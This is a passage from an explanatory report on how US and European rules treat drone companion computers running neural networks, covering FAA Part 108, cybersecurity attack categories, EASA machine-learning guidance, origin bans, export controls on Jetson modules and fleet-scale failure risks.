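Makers would also have to inspect and test each drone, collect flight data and keep it for at least two years, according to Pilot Institute. The FAA could ask to see that data. If the records separate companion-computer failures from other faults, they could give researchers the large count they lack of how often these computers fail in flight.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule makes the onboard computer more important, partly because a "flight coordinator" would give high-level commands to automated drones, possibly several at a time, instead of steering one by hand. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports commenters' objection that this removes a human safeguard. The objection is strongest for slow problems, such as a drone drifting off its route, because a person watching over a radio link could rarely react in time to fast ones, such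 as an approaching tree.

The other change concerns collisions with crewed aircraft. In most places, a Part 108 drone would only have to avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, which takes a radio receiver and simple geometry. Over the most crowded areas, it would also have to detect aircraft that don't. Ryan reports that AOPA, an association of private pilots, wants every Part 108 drone to be able to do this. A camera with a neural network is one way to do it, and radar is another. If the FAA agreed, detecting these aircraft would go from optional to essential for safety on every flight. It would also raise the distant-aircraft problem, which makes simple monitors inadequate.

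### Software attacks and physical attacks

Part 108 would require makers to protect their drones from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025) explains that the term includes malware and attacks through a software supplier, but not physical attacks or jamming. The FAA used the same term in *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposal for large aeroplanes that lists maintenance laptops and USB devices among the possible attack routes. Plugging in a cable therefore probably counts as an electronic interaction.

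The FAA has not ruled on the attacks that researchers have demonstrated on drone-class chips, but the definition suggests the following division:

| Attack | Would the maker have to protect against it? |
|---|---|
| A malicious program floods the memory or flips bits in it | Yes |
| Someone installs altered software through a cable | Probably |
| Someone disturbs the chip's voltage to bypass secure boot | Probably not |
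| Someone measures a captured chip's emissions to recover weights | Probably not |
| Someone places a misleading image in front of the camera | Unclear |

Leaving out physical attacks makes sense for an airliner, which is behind airport fences whenever it is on the ground. It makes less sense for a delivery drone, because anyone could buy or steal one and study it at home. What they learn might help them attack other drones of the same model remotely.

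The proposal also sets no technical minimum such as secure boot or encrypted storage. The FAA expects to accept standards similar to the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organises a company's security work but doesn't prescribe how its products start up. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that such flexible requirements could lead to disputes over how much security is enough.

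Operators would have to report a security incident within 96 hours of when it happens, even if they discover it later. An attack on a neural network's weights could go unnoticed for weeks, so the deadline could pass before the operator knows about it. Makers would have 10 days to report an "identified hazard", a term the proposal does not define. A newly published flaw in a Jetson module's start-up software might count as one.

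In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act is more specific than the drone rules. It covers most products that contain software but exempts those certified under EU aviation law, so it applies to ordinary uncertified drones. Since September 11, 2026, their makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 11, 2027, they must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and protect stored data where the risk calls for it, for example by encrypting it. A maker who uses a Jetson module will depend on NVIDIA for many of those updates.

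EU aviation law has its own security rules, Part-IS, which EASA says took effect in two stages, in October 2025 and February 2026. They apply to organisations such as approved aircraft designers and airlines. A company that makes only open-category drones doesn't need such an approval, so the rules don't apply to it.

### Europe's drafts for machine learning

None of the rules described so far deals specifically with neural networks. EASA has proposed a first set of specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Level 1, in which AI assists a person, and Level 2, in which a person and an AI system work together. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.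 A separate EASA document lists drone makers and operators among those affected.

A drone that dodges a tree at 10 m/s does so without a person's approval, so it fits neither level well. It is closer to Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the person may be far away or absent. EASA (2026) added this level in a draft concept paper released for comment in June. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, as the navigation networks in the low-voltage experiments did. A concept paper is non-binding guidance, so the kind of autonomy that drones need most is also the furthest from having binding rules.

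The June draft builds on a 2024 version that does address moving a network from the training computer to the aircraft. Under that version, developers should check that converting the network for its final hardware, for instance by quantizing it, has not changed the behaviour they rely on. They should also assess differences between the computer they tested on and the one on the aircraft. For the chip itself, the 2024 version relies on existing hardware guidance, so it does not make a commercial GPU any easier to approve.

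That approach would catch a careless conversion to 8-bit weights. It would be less useful against a bit that flips after take-off, because the running network would then differ from the one that passed the tests. EASA's contents list for the concept paper shows a separate chapter on security for machine learning. The paper directs developers to look for threats that ordinary software doesn't face, such as tampered training data and deceptive inputs.

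EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, and its US counterpart SAE International are developing a more detailed standard, ED-324 (also called ARP6983), for aircraft and ground equipment that contain machine learning. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the same month, gives the two organisations' target as June 2026.

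They seem to have missed it. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, and there appears to have been no announcement of its publication by early December 2026. Drone makers will also have to wait for some related documents. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives target dates of the end of 2026 for a report on the security of AI systems and mid-2027 for one on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

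### Where the parts come from

The United States regulates the origin of a drone's parts more strictly than their reliability. The Department of Defense may not buy drones made in China, or drones whose flight controller, radio, camera or operating software comes from there. Congress has since extended limits on Chinese drones to other federal agencies. From December 2027, agencies also may not buy certain electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, two of which make memory.

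The defence list does not name companion computers. On a literal reading, a drone could therefore run its neural networks on a Chinese Rockchip RK3588, as long as a separate flight controller from elsewhere flies the aircraft. If the same chip did both jobs, it would fall under the ban. When Congress wrote the law, it saw the danger mainly in data leaving the drone, and the list reflects that. Leaving out companion computers makes little sense today, because they receive every camera image and can command the flight controller.

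Private buyers face restrictions too. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and foreign-made "critical components", such as flight controllers and navigation systems. Models it had already approved can stay on sale. In January 2026 the FCC exempted some products, initially until the start of 2027, including those the Pentagon had vetted. A companion computer might count as part of a navigation system, but its makers would need the FCC to confirm this.

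Part 108 would also restrict eligibility to drones made in the United States or in a country that has an airworthiness agreement with the United States covering drones, according to DLA Piper. No such agreement exists. Manufacturers and public safety agencies say the provision would exclude most drones now in use. Pilot Institute notes that these include drones made by DJI.

Country-of-origin rules can reduce the risk that a hostile government orders a supplier to hide something in a chip or an update, but they do little about ordinary flaws. For example, the Jetson start-up weaknesses that needed repeated fixes in 2026 were in an American company's software. An American-made drone can also contain a processor designed in America but made in a foreign factory, such as the Orin chips, which Samsung produces. A buyer worried about tampering would learn more from signed firmware and a list of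 the software on board than from the drone's country of origin.

### What export controls achieve

Other rules control where chips may be exported. US limits on selling AI chips to China depend on a score, calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operand. Under the thresholds set in October 2023, a chip that scores below 1,600 is exempt from these limits. The Orin NX performs 78 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 78 × 8 = 624. The limits are aimed at data centres that train large models, and a chip for steering a drone scores well below the threshold.

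Since 2022 the United States and its allies have banned the export of almost all processors to Russia, regardless of performance, and NVIDIA announced in March 2022 that it had stopped selling there. Yet its Jetson modules are still being found in Russian weapons. Analysts found a Jetson TX2 in the Lancet attack drone early in the war. Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a public catalogue of foreign parts in Russian weapons, and in 2025 it reported Jetson Orin modules in a version of the Shahed and in a smaller attack drone, the V2U. The module in the V2U sat on a circuit board from a Chinese company. The Molniya drones whose unencrypted storage Ukrainian experts read in 2026 also carried Orin modules.

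NVIDIA's decision not to sell to Russia, even if genuine, may have little effect, because the company sells Jetsons through distributors to universities, hobbyists and small companies around the world. The modules are also easy to carry. An Orin NX without its heatsink takes up about 30 cubic centimetres, so a thousand would fit in a 30-litre suitcase. A customs officer would have to find that suitcase within a huge legal trade in similar parts.

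Export controls make the chips more expensive. The Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies estimated in 2025 that prices of export-controlled goods sold from China to Russia had risen 87% since 2021, compared with 9% for the same kinds of goods sold elsewhere. An 87% increase would add about $217 to the price of a Jetson Orin Nano kit, which sold for $249 in late 2024. That is a noticeable addition to the cost of a cheap, single-use plywood drone, but a minor one for a weapon that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

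Even a perfect ban on Jetsons might not stop the drones from flying, because other chips can do similar work. The RK3588 is slower than an Orin NX, but it ran the *RiskFly* planner fast enough to leave a drone's safe speed almost unchanged. With a larger network, the slower chip could reduce that speed much more. Developers would also have to spend months adapting their software, which can matter in a war. The controls are best understood as adding expense and delay, and they won't keep neural networks out of cheap weapons.

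### How strict should the rules be?

Lenient rules are easiest to defend for light drones. A 250-gram drone at 19 m/s has 45 joules of kinetic energy, less than a ten-thousandth that of the heaviest Part 108 drone at full speed. If its vision chip fails, the likely result is a broken drone. Drone flights can also replace dangerous work, such as climbing a mast to inspect it.

Strict rules can also keep old technology in service. During the four years Matternet spent on its type certificate, NVIDIA replaced its Xavier modules with the Orin. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* presents the move away from case-by-case approval as a way to expand commercial flights. The move could also help security, because drones would stay exposed for longer if their maker had to repeat months of tests before each security fix.

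These arguments weaken as fleets grow. If the example fleet of 50,000 drones lost control once per 10,000 flight hours, the rate allowed at SORA's level IV, it would have 1,000 such losses a year. Most of the drones might come down in fields, but the total is still significant if many of the flights cross towns.

The average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. With 10 million flying hours a year, about 1,100 of these drones are in the air at any moment. Random faults would bring down two or three drones a day, in different places. A flaw in shared software that causes failures on a particular date could affect all 1,100 at once. Part 108's limit of 100 active aircraft per delivery permit would not prevent this, because hundreds of permit holders could fly the same model.

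A regulator could therefore base the requirements partly on how many drones share the same chip and software, which is not a factor in any of the categories above. A small maker could keep using a commercial module with few formalities. A company flying tens of thousands of drones over cities would have to show that the flight controller can still land the drone if the companion computer fails.

The example fleet's maker could also have to release updates in stages. If it first updated 500 drones, they would together fly about 270 hours a day and reach 3,000 hours in about 11 days. If the new software didn't fail in that time, this would be enough to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours. For an urgent security fix, 11 days may be too long, and the maker would have to weigh the known flaw in the old software against the risk that the update has unknown flaws.
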